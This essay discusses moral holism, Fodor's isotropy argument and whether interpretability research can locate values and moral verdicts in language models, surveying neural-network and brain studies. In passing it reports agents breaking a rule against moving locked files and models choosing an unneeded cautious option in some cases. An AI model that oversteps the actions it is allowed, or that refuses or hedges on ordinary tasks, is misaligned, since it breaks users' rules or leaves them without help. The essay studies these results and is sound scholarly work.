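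v = a·x + b·y + c·x·y

Here v is the overall case for the act, x is the amount of pleasure it gives the agent, and y is 1 if the act is cruel and 0 if it is not. A unit of pleasure contributes a to an act that is not cruel, cruelty contributes b, and c is how much cruelty changes the contribution of each unit of pleasure. Statisticians call the last term an interaction. Clark and Golder, in *Interaction Models*, recommend it for effects that depend on context, such as the effect of foreign aid on economic growth.

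Let a = 2, b = −5 and c = −6. A harmless act that gives two units of pleasure scores 2 × 2 = 4. A cruel act that gives none scores −5, and a cruel act that gives two units scores 4 − 5 − 12 = −13. One more unit of pleasure changes the score by a + c·y, which is 2 when the act is harmless and −4 when it is cruel, so pleasure makes a harmless act better and a cruel act worse.

If c were 0, the cruel act with two units of pleasure would score 4 − 5 = −1. It would still be wrong, but Tyler's pleasure would count slightly in its favour. So the verdict on a single case can't show whether cruelty has outweighed the pleasure or reversed its effect. To find out, one would have to compare equally cruel acts that differ in how much the agent enjoys them.

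The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), by the philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, sets out a vocabulary for the ways in which context can affect a reason. The fact that a remark is funny is normally a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, that may defeat the reason, leaving the humour with no force at all. A gloomy atmosphere may intensify the reason, and other circumstances may attenuate it. With a = 2, each of these effects corresponds to a different value of c:

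| c | Contribution of each unit of x when y is present | What y does to the reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | intensifies it |
| 0 | 2 | leaves it unchanged |
| −1 | 1 | attenuates it |
| −2 | 0 | defeats it |
| −6 | −4 | reverses it |

McKeever and Ridge also describe enablers, such as an audience that will appreciate the joke. In that case a is 0 and c is positive, so the humour counts only when such an audience is there.

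### Features that always count the same way

The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic opposing view in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed seven kinds of duty, including duties to keep promises and to improve oneself. He thought that breaking a promise always counts against an act, even when something more important outweighs it. But he also thought that no general rule could settle how much each duty counts, and Berker reads him as letting the weight of a reason vary from case to case. On that reading, a + c·y in the formula could grow or shrink but never reach zero or change sign. Ross and Dancy therefore agree that context matters but disagree about whether it can cancel or reverse a reason.

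Dancy looks for counterexamples. Suppose I promise not to keep my next three promises. It is then far from clear that having made each of those three is a reason to keep it. It may also be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but his sweat hardly gives anyone a reason to do so. Followers of Ross answer that only some reasons are basic. Dancy illustrates this reply with his son Hugh, whose expecting him in London is sometimes a reason to go and sometimes not. This variation is compatible with Ross's view if Hugh's expectation matters only when it rests on a promise, and the promise always counts the same way.

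Dancy also asks how anyone could learn from one case that a feature must count the same way in all the others. One answer is to imagine that the feature is the only relevant one and see which way it would then count. Dancy objects that this is like measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by imagining the match without any other players. The test would also miss features that matter only when others do.

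However, people can easily mistake an outweighed reason for a defeated one. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher who builds computer models of moral judgment, imagines a man stuck in the only exit from a cave, trapping many people inside. In one version they can escape only by killing him, in another only by seriously wounding him, and in a third just by asking him to make an effort to move. Many people think the killing is permissible and doubt that it counts against the act at all. But if saving so many lives meant that the killing no longer counted against the act, killing the man should seem morally similar to asking him to move. It seems much more like wounding him, which suggests that the killing still counts against the act.

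Berker quotes Dancy as allowing possible exceptions to holism, which are reasons that may never vary, probably including "the intentional inflicting of undeserved pain". In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Cullity discusses what he calls weak particularism, on which some considerations can switch between counting for and against an action and others cannot. The examples support this position better than they support the claim that every reason can switch in this way.

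Some philosophers would keep all reasons constant by building the context into them. Call pleasure in a harmless act h and pleasure in a cruel act k. The formula

v = 2h − 4k − 5y

gives the same score as the earlier one in every case, but now each feature always counts in the same direction. Dancy replies that this confuses a reason with the conditions under which it is a reason. If I promised freely, the promise counts in favour of keeping it, whereas the absence of a threat only allows it to count. That may be right about reasons, but the two formulas cannot differ in their verdicts. For a neural network, they correspond to different things that researchers might find: one quantity for pleasure whose effect reverses, or two quantities whose effects are steady.

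### Why holism does not rule out principles

Dancy, a moral particularist, argues from the holism of reasons that moral thought does not depend on principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* mentions another motive for this view, which is that brilliant philosophers have searched for principles for centuries without finding any that are widely accepted.

McKeever and Ridge reply that holism is compatible with principles, because a principle can specify when a reason counts. On their reading, Kant thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act when it is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise does not count at all. Similarly, in the formula for pleasure and cruelty, the contribution of pleasure changes sign, but a, b and c are the same in every case and together amount to a principle.

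Dancy answers that if holism is true, any such principle would be a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge respond that this depends on what goodness is. If being good simply is being a pleasure without malice, then it is no accident that pleasure stops being good when it is malicious. Their response seems enough to block the inference from holism to the absence of principles, though it does not show that any principles exist.

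Dancy also claims that reasons need not combine by simple addition. Berker takes particularists to hold that no finite formula describes how reasons combine, and argues that this leaves them without a clear idea of what a reason is. He draws a comparison with gravity. Physicists can speak of the force that one body exerts on another because there is a rule for that force and another for adding forces together. If each force instead depended on every other body present, and no formula led from the separate forces to the total, it would be unclear what it meant to call something a force on a body. In the same way, if a fact can count either for or against an action and no general rule connects reasons to verdicts, "counts in favour" becomes a metaphor whose literal meaning nobody can state.

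*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* starts from the fact that people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible if the acts we call right had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms. On their view, competent speakers must have picked up some pattern, even if they cannot state it.

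In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy accepted that learners need similarities between cases, but denied that only someone who believes in principles can provide them. His encyclopedia entry compares moral knowledge to knowing the word "and". The word has slightly different meanings in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", and a competent speaker knows a range of uses with no common core. But this seems to weaken only the demand for a simple pattern, because speakers still apply "and" correctly in new sentences, so something they learned carries over. Dancy also made the testable suggestion that artificial neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without moral rules.

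### Guarini's networks

Guarini trained small networks to classify descriptions of one person killing another or letting the other die. In the version he analysed most closely, the two people were Jack and Jill, and the descriptions could include six motives and eight consequences, such as revenge or saving many innocent lives. The network had 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. It received each description a phrase at a time, and 24 further units stored the previous state of the hidden units as a working memory. Guarini trained it on 59 cases to output 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one, then tested it on another 267. Networks learned much faster when they also received the correct answer for each partial description, and some could not learn without this.

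The training data didn't specify which cases were alike, but the network's hidden units came to arrange them by similarity. Guarini found that the direction in which the hidden states varied most separated permissible from impermissible cases. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and relief from extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end.

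The exception involved training cases that Guarini had based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which someone wakes up attached to a famous violinist who will die without the use of that person's kidneys. Letting someone die to escape a burden imposed by force was labeled permissible, but killing for the same purpose was labeled impermissible. The network's output matched these labels, but in its hidden units, a case of killing to escape such a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Guarini measured this with a distance that accounts for how widely each group spreads in each direction.

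Guarini also tested the features separately. The network classified the bare description "Jill kills Jack", which was not in its training data, as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless input but kept the escape from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. Guarini concluded that the two features pull in opposite directions throughout the network, and that escape outweighs killing in the hidden units but not at the output. He argued that if killing and escape formed a single indivisible reason, it would be hard to explain why the combined case resembles the permissible ones.

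The three outputs alone would not support this conclusion. Suppose killing contributes −1, escape contributes 2, and the interaction between them is −2. Killing alone scores −1, escape alone scores 2, and the two together score −1 + 2 − 2 = −1, which matches the signs Guarini observed. Yet escape adds nothing once killing is present. The evidence that escape still counts comes from the hidden units, and Guarini acknowledges that it depends on the choice of distance measure. He calls the analysis preliminary. The network also learned from labels he chose, in a world with only two kinds of act, so it can show that a system may learn moral classification through steady contributions, but not that people do.

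His argument about generalisation depends less on the details of the network. If a feature had no tendency to count either way outside the cases already learned, a system would have to store a separate verdict for every combination of features and would have nothing to apply to a new one. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, also by Guarini, raises a related doubt about whether Dancy's view can explain how cases can be more or less similar. Dancy can answer that reasons have default directions, which context may reverse, but this is a much milder holism that allows a good deal of regularity.

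Guarini also describes a possibility between principles and particularism. A network's states might show strong tendencies for features to count one way, and the network might need those tendencies to learn. But the list of exceptions might be too long for anyone to use in reasoning. No one could then state the principle in ordinary language, but the states would still have a pattern that we could describe mathematically. Guarini does not claim that his own network is like this, and it is probably too simple to be.

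### Verdicts that have to fit together

The idea that verdicts depend on fit is best known from John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares her judgments about particular cases with general principles that might explain them. When the two conflict, she may give up either, and she continues until her judgments and principles agree. If Anna cannot find a relevant difference between what she did and what her brother did, she has to excuse him, blame herself, or change her view of promises. Which option is best depends on what other judgments and principles each would require her to revise, so she cannot decide by looking at her own case alone.

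There is some evidence that people adjust their judgments so that they fit together. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked people to rate several arguments separately and then to decide a legal dispute involving the same arguments. By the time they reached a verdict, their ratings had shifted to support it, even though the arguments were on different subjects.

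However, Rawls was describing how people can justify their moral views, and people make most judgments too quickly to compare them with everything else they think. Anna's first judgment of herself, for example, took no account of her brother. How well a judgment fits with her other views may therefore affect how she revises it but not how she first makes it. The method also faces the objection that prejudices can fit together, so agreement among a person's judgments does not show that they are right.

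### Values and beliefs ascribed together

A numerical example illustrates Davidson's claim. Suppose another hour in bed is worth 3 to Anna, and she will get up only if the importance she gives to the promise, multiplied by the probability she gives to the flight leaving, is more than 3. The product is 1 if the promise matters 10 to her and she thinks the flight has a 10% chance of leaving, but it is also 1 if the promise matters 2 and she thinks the chance is 50%. She stays in bed in both cases, so an onlooker cannot tell how much she cares about the promise. Davidson argued in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) that an interpreter can make progress only by assuming that the other person's beliefs are mostly true and consistent.

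More observations help, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had shown in 1926 how to separate belief from value by offering the right choices. Suppose Anna prefers a day off to a free lunch. Offer her one ticket that gives the day off if it rains and the lunch if it stays dry, and another with the prizes reversed. If p is her probability of rain, and D and L are the values of the day off and the lunch, she will be indifferent between the tickets only if

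p·D + (1 − p)·L = p·L + (1 − p)·D

which simplifies to (2p − 1)(D − L) = 0. Since D and L differ, p must be ½. The experimenter has now found one of her beliefs without knowing how much she values either prize, and can use bets on rain to measure her values.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that behaviour can never separate beliefs from values. But it requires Anna to choose consistently and to understand the tickets as the experimenter does. Davidson knew Ramsey's method well and concluded that an interpreter has to work out what people mean, believe and value all at once. However, his claim is about what an observer needs to ascribe a value, and it does not follow that values and beliefs are mixed together inside the person.

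### Holding one claim without the others

A utilitarian who adds up pleasures and subtracts pains can accept isotropy and reject the holism of reasons, because any fact might affect how much pain an act will cause, but pain always counts against the act. The formula for pleasure and cruelty has the holism of reasons without isotropy, because pleasure changes sign but only x and y can affect the result. Fit plays no role in the formula either, since its verdict on one case doesn't depend on its verdicts on others. A judge who cares a great deal about making her rulings fit together might still think that each consideration always counts in the same direction, and adjust only the weights.

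Davidson's claim can hold even when none of the others do. Suppose a gambler cares only about money and is unsure only about whether a coin is fair. She has one value, which never varies, and almost no facts to consider. If she turns down a bet, an observer still cannot tell whether she distrusts the coin or thinks the prize too small. Conversely, a programmer could write a machine's utilities in a table and let any fact affect its choices. The programmer could then read what the machine values without working out what it believes. Davidson might object that the numbers in the table are utilities only because of how they combine with the machine's beliefs to produce its choices. Even if that is what makes them values, they would still be in one place.

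## Does holism imply that nothing can be located?

A programmer who types a machine's utilities into a table knows exactly where they are. Nobody types values into a language model, and Fodor's argument, extended from belief to value, seems to show that a search for them will fail. The extended argument has five premises:

1. Judging what is good or right is a central process, like settling what to believe.
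2. Central processes are isotropic and Quinean.
3. Isotropic and Quinean processes are not encapsulated.
4. If a process is not encapsulated, there is no stable match between its parts and its functions.
5. Interpretability needs a stable match between parts and functions.

The conclusion of this argument is that interpretability cannot locate value judgments. Some people would reject its early premises. Mikhail's moral grammar would make moral judgment a specialised step, and Fodor's critics doubt that everyday thought is as isotropic as science. The premise that isotropic processes are unencapsulated is harder to deny. But even someone who accepts all these premises can reject the conclusion, because it also depends on an inference from what information a process can use to which parts of the network carry it out.

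Fodor worded that step cautiously, but the argument depends on the strong claim that unencapsulated processes have no stable parts for researchers to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists encapsulation and a fixed neural architecture as separate features, so a system without encapsulation might still have a fixed architecture.

### How close a match interpretability needs

Suppose a researcher says that a model adds 27 and 35 by adding the units, carrying 1 and then adding the tens. The model's answer, 62, does not show that she is right, because the model could have reached it another way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation faithful only to the extent that the intermediate results it describes match the activations in the model's successive layers. The steps of a faithful explanation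 have to be "locatable" in the model.

This supports the premise that interpretability needs a match between parts and functions, but the match can be looser than the one Fodor's anatomist wanted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect the relevant parts to be features, which are generally not single neurons or weights. Researchers have to infer them, much as physicists inferred subatomic particles. The match also only has to hold for a stated range of inputs. An account of how a model judges short stories about theft can be faithful for those stories even if it is useless for explaining how the model handles tax law.

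Interpretability could still fail if a network had stable parts that nobody understood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the field depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They connect understanding with compression, as when an equation and a starting position replace a long record of a pendulum's movements. If holism meant that a model's moral judgments depended on an enormous list of exceptions, a researcher might locate every part and still not understand the judgments, having no account of them much shorter than the list.

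### Parts that can draw on anything

Brain researchers have often used damage to identify the brain's parts. If one injury impairs speech but not face recognition, and an injury elsewhere does the reverse, they infer that the two abilities depend on different parts. In *Modularity and the Possibility of a Cognitive Neuroscience of Central Systems*, Goel and Grafman (1993) accept that this method presupposes modules of some kind, but argue that Fodor's case against modular central systems is too narrow to undermine the method. A module may be a procedure that exchanges little information with other procedures, or a physical mechanism whose pieces interact mainly with one another. Fodor's argument is about the flow of information, so it doesn't settle how the mechanism divides into parts.

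Fodor's own book suggests a counterexample. It describes an older idea of "horizontal" faculties, such as memory, which do the same job whatever the subject. As Goel and Grafman explain it, we would use the same memory to recall a mother's face and a movement of Brahms's *German Requiem*, and that memory could in principle have access to anything in the mind. If such a faculty has a fixed place in the brain, it is an unencapsulated part with a stable function, so a researcher could find memory but not a part that handles music.

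### How local steps can be sensitive to everything

Ron McClamrock's *Holism Without Tears* (1989) argues most directly against inferring from holism that there are no parts. McClamrock accepts that anything might bear on anything else. Suppose a woman's coffee was bought by a friend who has been urging her to vote Republican. Learning the coffee's brand could change her vote if she knows that decent people are boycotting it. But McClamrock questions whether each step in her thinking must also be open to influence from everything. A computer routine that multiplies 24 by 19 needs only those two numbers. The request may depend on a company's entire accounts, but the accounts don't affect how the routine works.

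He develops the idea with a blotchy picture that most people cannot make out. Once someone tells them that it shows a Dalmatian sniffing the ground, they see the dog and can say which paw is furthest forward. Their knowledge has changed what they see, which looks like evidence that vision is not encapsulated, but McClamrock suggests that priming could explain the change. People recognise the word "doctor" faster if they have just seen "nurse". Thinking of a dog might similarly prime vision from inside, by supplying an image to compare with the picture.

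On this account, vision works from the light reaching the eye, a mental image supplied to it, and its own rules. Which image it receives can depend on anything the person believes. For example, a man who thinks a dark path is full of dangerous animals will probably have images of lurking animals in mind. Everything he knows can therefore affect his vision indirectly, though very little affects it directly.

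McClamrock suggests that thought could also consist of domains that pass limited information to one another. The receiving domain doesn't have to use a message in the way the sending domain did. In a computer, an instruction that loads a register from a certain place in memory may fetch the next digit of a sum in one program and the next letter of a text in another. An engineer can describe exactly what the instruction does without knowing whether it is fetching a digit or a letter. A domain also doesn't need to be in a single physical place, just as a corporation's purchasing department may have staff in every building.

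One objection is that something still has to choose which image or message to pass on, and McClamrock admits that this choice can depend on anything. His account of vision therefore moves the holism into that choice. He replies partly by questioning how holistic real thinking is. In a well-known experiment, people learn that 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue, and that a witness who is right 80% of the time says a cab in an accident was blue. Most conclude that it probably was. But the chance of a blue cab that the witness identifies correctly is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, and the chance of a green cab that the witness mistakes for blue is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. The cab was more likely green, and most people got this wrong because they ignored the share of cabs of each color, which they had just been told.

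McClamrock concludes that holism may describe what an ideal thinker would work out, while real people reach their beliefs by local steps. The cab problem only weakly supports this, because people can overlook relevant facts even if the facts they do use come from across all their beliefs.

His main claim is more modest and doesn't depend on the experiment. It is that holism leaves open whether thought has separable parts, and that only the success or failure of psychology can settle the question. He also concedes that the parts, if they exist, come together and are hard to separate, and reports that Fodor told him in conversation that this practical difficulty was the real worry. The difficulty is much smaller for artificial networks because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers can measure every activation exactly, change any of them, and repeat the experiment perfectly.

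### A verdict that any of a hundred facts can reverse

Suppose a network judges acts from 100 facts. Each fact is +1 if it favours the act and −1 if it counts against it, and the network adds them to a slight presumption in the act's favour:

z = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀

The act is permissible if z is positive and wrong if z is negative. z is always odd, so it can't be zero. If 50 facts favour the act and 50 count against it, z is 1, and reversing any favourable fact brings it down to −1. The facts can divide evenly in about 10²⁹ ways. If 60 facts favour the act, z is 1 + 60 − 40 = 21, and reversing any single fact leaves the verdict unchanged. Every fact is decisive in some cases and makes no difference in others, so there is no fixed list of decisive facts.

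Yet z is a single number, and the network could store it along one direction. A researcher could then read the verdict with a probe, reverse it by shifting the activations along that direction, or erase it by removing the direction.

No part of the network needs to receive all 100 facts either. Ten components could each add up ten facts, and an eleventh could add their subtotals to the presumption. If one favourable fact became unfavourable, its group's subtotal might fall from 4 to 2, and the total from 1 to −1. The eleventh component receives only the ten subtotals, and nobody could tell from those which fact had changed. This illustrates McClamrock's point, since the verdict depends on every fact even though each step is local.

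Reasons that change sign make no difference to this. Let x₁ be the agent's pleasure and x₂ whether the act is harmless (+1) or cruel (−1), and replace the sum with

z = x₁x₂ + x₃ + … + x₁₀₀

Pleasure now favours a harmless act and counts against a cruel one, but the verdict is still the sign of one number.

In the most extreme case, the network would multiply all the facts together:

z = x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀₀

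Reversing any one fact now always reverses the verdict, and whether a fact favours an act depends on all 99 others. Even so, a chain of 99 identical steps can compute z, each multiplying the result so far by the next fact. The verdict can therefore be located, but the individual facts have no steady weights, because each one counts in favour exactly as often as it counts against. An auditor would find no steady weight for honesty to measure in this network. So extreme holism about reasons could leave verdicts easy to find while removing the standing values that auditors care about.

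The example is a limited guide to real models because the difference between a model's scores for "wrong" and "justified" is always a single number, however the model computes it. The model might have one procedure for theft, another for promises and hundreds more, and combine their results only in the final scores. To show that the model's judgments share more than this last step, a researcher would have to find the number in earlier layers and show that it affects verdicts across subjects and wordings.

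### Fixed weights and temporary connections

Fodor expected the important connections in a central system to be temporary, as they are in a transformer. When the model processes "morally", an attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose "stealing", "medicine" and "dying" are the only earlier tokens and score 2, 0 and 1. Their shares are proportional to e², e⁰ and e¹, or 67%, 9% and 24%. If "rich" replaces "dying" and scores −1, the head still takes in information from the same three positions, but "rich" gets only 4% and the share of "stealing" rises to 84%.

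However, the same weights produce the scores for both sentences. A map of which words influenced which would have to be redrawn for each sentence, but one description of how the head assigns scores would apply to all of them. A head could therefore have a stable function even though its connections change with each input. Each score also depends on only two vectors, one from the current token and one from the earlier token, so computing a score is a local step, although the head as a whole can draw on any part of the text so far.

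Written reasoning complicates the search for a location, because the model runs through all its layers again for every token it writes. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied how reasoning affects small agents that had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. The agent sometimes learned that a file's lock had changed, but had to work out from the history whether the file was now locked. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts without reasoning, and in about 2% when it reasoned before each action. Also keeping its earlier reasoning in the prompt made little difference in short episodes.

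Old notes could even do harm. In 75 cases, a note correctly recorded a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the agent moved the locked file in 31 of these cases when it still had its notes and in 10 when it didn't. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave the agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, it acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it.

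*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes similar results from simulated grid worlds. The agents' preferences among actions sharpened around a certain point in their reasoning. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from another decision, the agents' actions followed it, but the researchers' edits to activations gave only limited control. Other edits might have worked better, so this is weak evidence that the decision had no location inside the model.

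None of these tasks was moral, but models could reach moral verdicts in a similar way when they reason in writing. A search confined to the final token might then find only where the model retrieves a conclusion from its own earlier text, and researchers would have to trace the conclusion back through the forward passes that generated that text. They could read the steps in the text, though models do not always write down what influences them.

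### The frame problem in language models

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 models or model versions on a task related to the one Fodor's robot failed. Each had to direct a visitor to a library and decide which of ten facts about the city mattered, including that a building was close to collapse and that some mimosa was in flower. Several commercial models consistently scored well. But the prompt listed all ten facts, and Fodor's problem is how to find relevant facts that nobody has listed.

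A question that spread on social media in February 2026 does require this. Someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, which would leave the dirty car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) calls this a modern example of the frame problem, because the question never mentions where the car is. A prompt that required structured reasoning raised one model's success rate from 0 to 85%.

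A model could also give the right answer just because it tends to recommend driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven models favoured walking. The models' preference for walking declined with distance along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, only lower by a roughly constant amount. If the need for the car had settled the matter, they would have favoured driving at every distance. The need for the car behaved like one term in the hundred-fact sum, which a short distance could outweigh. The study measured only the models' answers, so it does not show that the models store such a sum.

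Li and colleagues also wrote 100 pairs of questions in which changing a few words, such as "couch" to "lamp", removes the hidden difficulty. They scored each model by how often it chose the cautious option when the difficulty was present, minus how often it did so when the difficulty was absent. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the cautious option when it should, but also did so 18% of the time when it shouldn't, for a score of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88. The people who had checked the questions scored 0.87. The researchers also tried three prompts designed to improve reasoning, testing each on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations produced a clear gain. They tested the models as they were in July 2026, and newer ones may do better.

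Sometimes a model has the relevant knowledge but does not apply it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions that use irrelevant numbers to distract from an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The researchers had selected questions that fooled a strong model, so this figure is a poor guide to everyday performance. When they asked about the relevant fact without the misleading task, models that had gone along with the plan could often state the fact.

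Models also lose track of situations that change. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, puzzles about moving objects between rooms and containers. It solved all the puzzles with 5 things to track and none with 20 or more. In most of the failures near its limit, its record of the situation was already wrong before it attempted an impossible move.

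Dividing the work into steps can help. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) had models update a description of the situation after each action, using a separate call for each update, before answering a question about the result. GPT-4o's accuracy at checking plans in one set of tests rose from 89% to 100%, though the method made a smaller model worse at some other tasks. This is roughly what one would expect if local steps can do holistic work when each step is reliable.

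So language models face a version of the frame problem, but where Fodor's robot gets stuck, they answer promptly and sometimes give a relevant fact too little weight or lose track of it. This matters for the search for values because most moral test cases are short and state every relevant fact. A component that controls verdicts on such cases may not control verdicts that depend on unstated facts.

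### Evidence from brains

Fodor thought that the anatomy of the brain supported him, so later brain research is a fair test of whether the brain areas behind flexible thinking are diffuse. In *Broad Domain Generality in Focal Regions of Frontal and Parietal Cortex*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013) scanned people doing harder and easier versions of seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. They analysed each brain separately, because averaging across people can make neighbouring regions seem to overlap. The same small regions were more active during the harder versions of very different tasks.

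Assem and colleagues (2020) later mapped this network more precisely and identified a core of ten areas in each hemisphere. Woolgar and colleagues (2018) found that damage to the network predicted a loss of general problem-solving ability, whereas damage to language areas did not. These regions resemble Fodor's horizontal faculties. Their locations are stable, contrary to what he expected of central systems, but they serve so many kinds of thought that locating them does little to show what a person is thinking.

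Values may have something closer to a common location. Chib, Rangel and colleagues (2009) found that activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked how much people valued food, trinkets and money. McNamee, Rangel and O'Doherty (2013) later found activity patterns there that were common to different kinds of goods, and patterns nearby that were specific to one kind. Hutcherson and colleagues (2015) extended this to moral dilemmas. Separate areas tracked people's emotional reactions and their assessment of the consequences, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected the two combined, much like the total in the hundred-fact example.

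This interpretation is controversial. Hayden and Niv (2021) argued that the brain may make choices without computing values at all, and that apparent value signals may reflect something else. Evidence from brain damage also fits poorly with the idea that every moral verdict depends on a single total. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) found that patients with damage to this area were unusually willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several, but judged less difficult cases normally. If all verdicts depended on a total in this area, the damage should have disrupted judgments of the less difficult cases too.

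Researchers have found less evidence of a brain region dedicated to morality. Young and Dungan (2012), in *Where in the Brain Is Morality? Everywhere and Maybe Nowhere*, concluded that moral judgment relies on regions that also handle emotion and reasoning about other people's minds. Hopp and colleagues (2023) later found patterns of activity across many regions that distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and some kinds of moral wrong from others. Brain scanners measure the combined activity of many neurons, so they could miss neurons within a shared region that respond only to moral questions. In an artificial network, researchers can check for such neurons individually.

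### Five questions to ask of a network

Holism does not imply that nothing can be located, so researchers have to find out by experiment what can be. They can test, for example, whether the verdict has a stable location, meaning that the same components or direction control it across subjects and wordings. If it does, Fodor was wrong to expect isotropic judgment to have diffuse parts, though the judgment could still be isotropic, as in the hundred-fact example. If the location keeps changing, that would support Fodor's expectation, unless the network has separate procedures for different subjects. Each procedure would then depend on only a limited range of facts, which would count against isotropy.

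If that location is also used for other difficult judgments, that would support the premise that value judgment is a central process. A location used only for moral judgments would fit Mikhail's moral grammar better, but it would not refute isotropy, since a domain-specific part need not be encapsulated.

The holism of reasons predicts that a direction for a value will not have the same effect in every context. If strengthening a direction for the agent's pleasure made the model judge harmless acts more favourably and cruel acts less favourably, that would support Dancy. If the effect differed only in size, Ross could be right that features always count the same way. The researcher would have to measure how much the verdict moves as well as whether it flips, and check that the direction stands for pleasure in both contexts.

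If judgments have to fit together, as in reflective equilibrium, changing one value alone should be difficult. Making a model care less about promises should also affect its views on contracts and loyalty, but leave its views on animal suffering largely unchanged. Damage to unrelated values would not support this kind of holism, because it could occur merely because the directions representing those values overlap. If researchers could change a model's view of promises without affecting closely related judgments, its values would depend on one another much less than this kind of holism suggests.

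The answer also depends on whether a network stores its goals separately from its beliefs. Davidson argued that an observer has to work out beliefs and values together. Suppose researchers found a part of a network that stayed the same when the network's beliefs changed, and could make the network pursue something else by altering that part alone. Beliefs and values would then be separate inside the network. Davidson could still be right about observers, because the researchers might have needed to interpret the network's behaviour to tell that the part was a goal. If they found no such part, beliefs and values might be mixed together inside the network, or the goal might be stored in a form that their methods could not detect.

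## The circuit that models use for moral and other judgments

The easiest of these questions to test is whether verdicts have a stable location. Researchers can find components that change a model's moral answers, then vary the subject and the wording to see whether the same components still matter. Liga and colleagues did this with 14 language models in November 2026. They found such components fairly easily, but working out what the components respond to was harder. For example, a component that changes the answer to "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" could be responding to the moral subject, the request to judge someone's conduct, or the word "morally" at the end.

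If the circuit responds only to moral subjects, the model has a specialised moral step of the kind Mikhail described. If it responds whenever the model judges conduct by some standard, it should matter just as much for a rude remark or a risky shortcut. If it responds to the word "morally", it should be active for a sentence that ends in "morally" but is about the harvest, and inactive for a theft described without the word.

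### Earlier searches for moral neurons

Most earlier studies compared moral statements with immoral or neutral ones, so they could not distinguish between these possibilities. Schacht and Lanquillon (2025), in *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of statements. One statement might say that people should help a stranger in distress, and the other that they may ignore him. They called a neuron moral if it was more active for the moral statement in at least 55 to 60% of pairs and the difference in activity was large enough. With 100 pairs, a neuron equally likely to be more active for either statement would reach 55% almost a fifth of the time, so the size of the difference they required matters a lot.

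When Schacht and Lanquillon ablated neurons associated with care, some models gave less empathetic replies, which suggests that these neurons affect what the models write. But they measured the effects with a probe they had trained to distinguish moral from neutral text, so a lower score could just mean that the model had written less about morality. Some neurons associated with sanctity also responded to punctuation or sentence structure, and ablating them sometimes made the text less coherent.

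In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a value or of its opposite and had them answer questions accordingly. They classed a neuron as value-related if the share of prompts that activated it differed by more than 3 percentage points between the two descriptions. For example, a neuron active in 54% of the prompts that favoured tradition and 50% of those that rejected it would qualify. Amplifying the neurons that were more active under one description and suppressing those more active under the other changed how strongly the answers expressed the value, as scored by a language model. The neurons can therefore influence which values a model expresses. But the models were following a description, so some of these neurons may just help them role-play.

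*Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) compares twelve values with one another. It measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over them:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the neuron's activity that falls on each value. The entropy is 0 if the neuron is active for only one value, and log 12, or about 2.5, if it is equally active for all of them. Choosing neurons with low entropy excludes those that respond to every value. But a neuron that responds to hospital vocabulary could still be chosen if most of the stories about one value were set in hospitals.

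*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses automatically generated descriptions to label neurons as ethics-related, and leaves open whether those neurons cause the model's verdicts.

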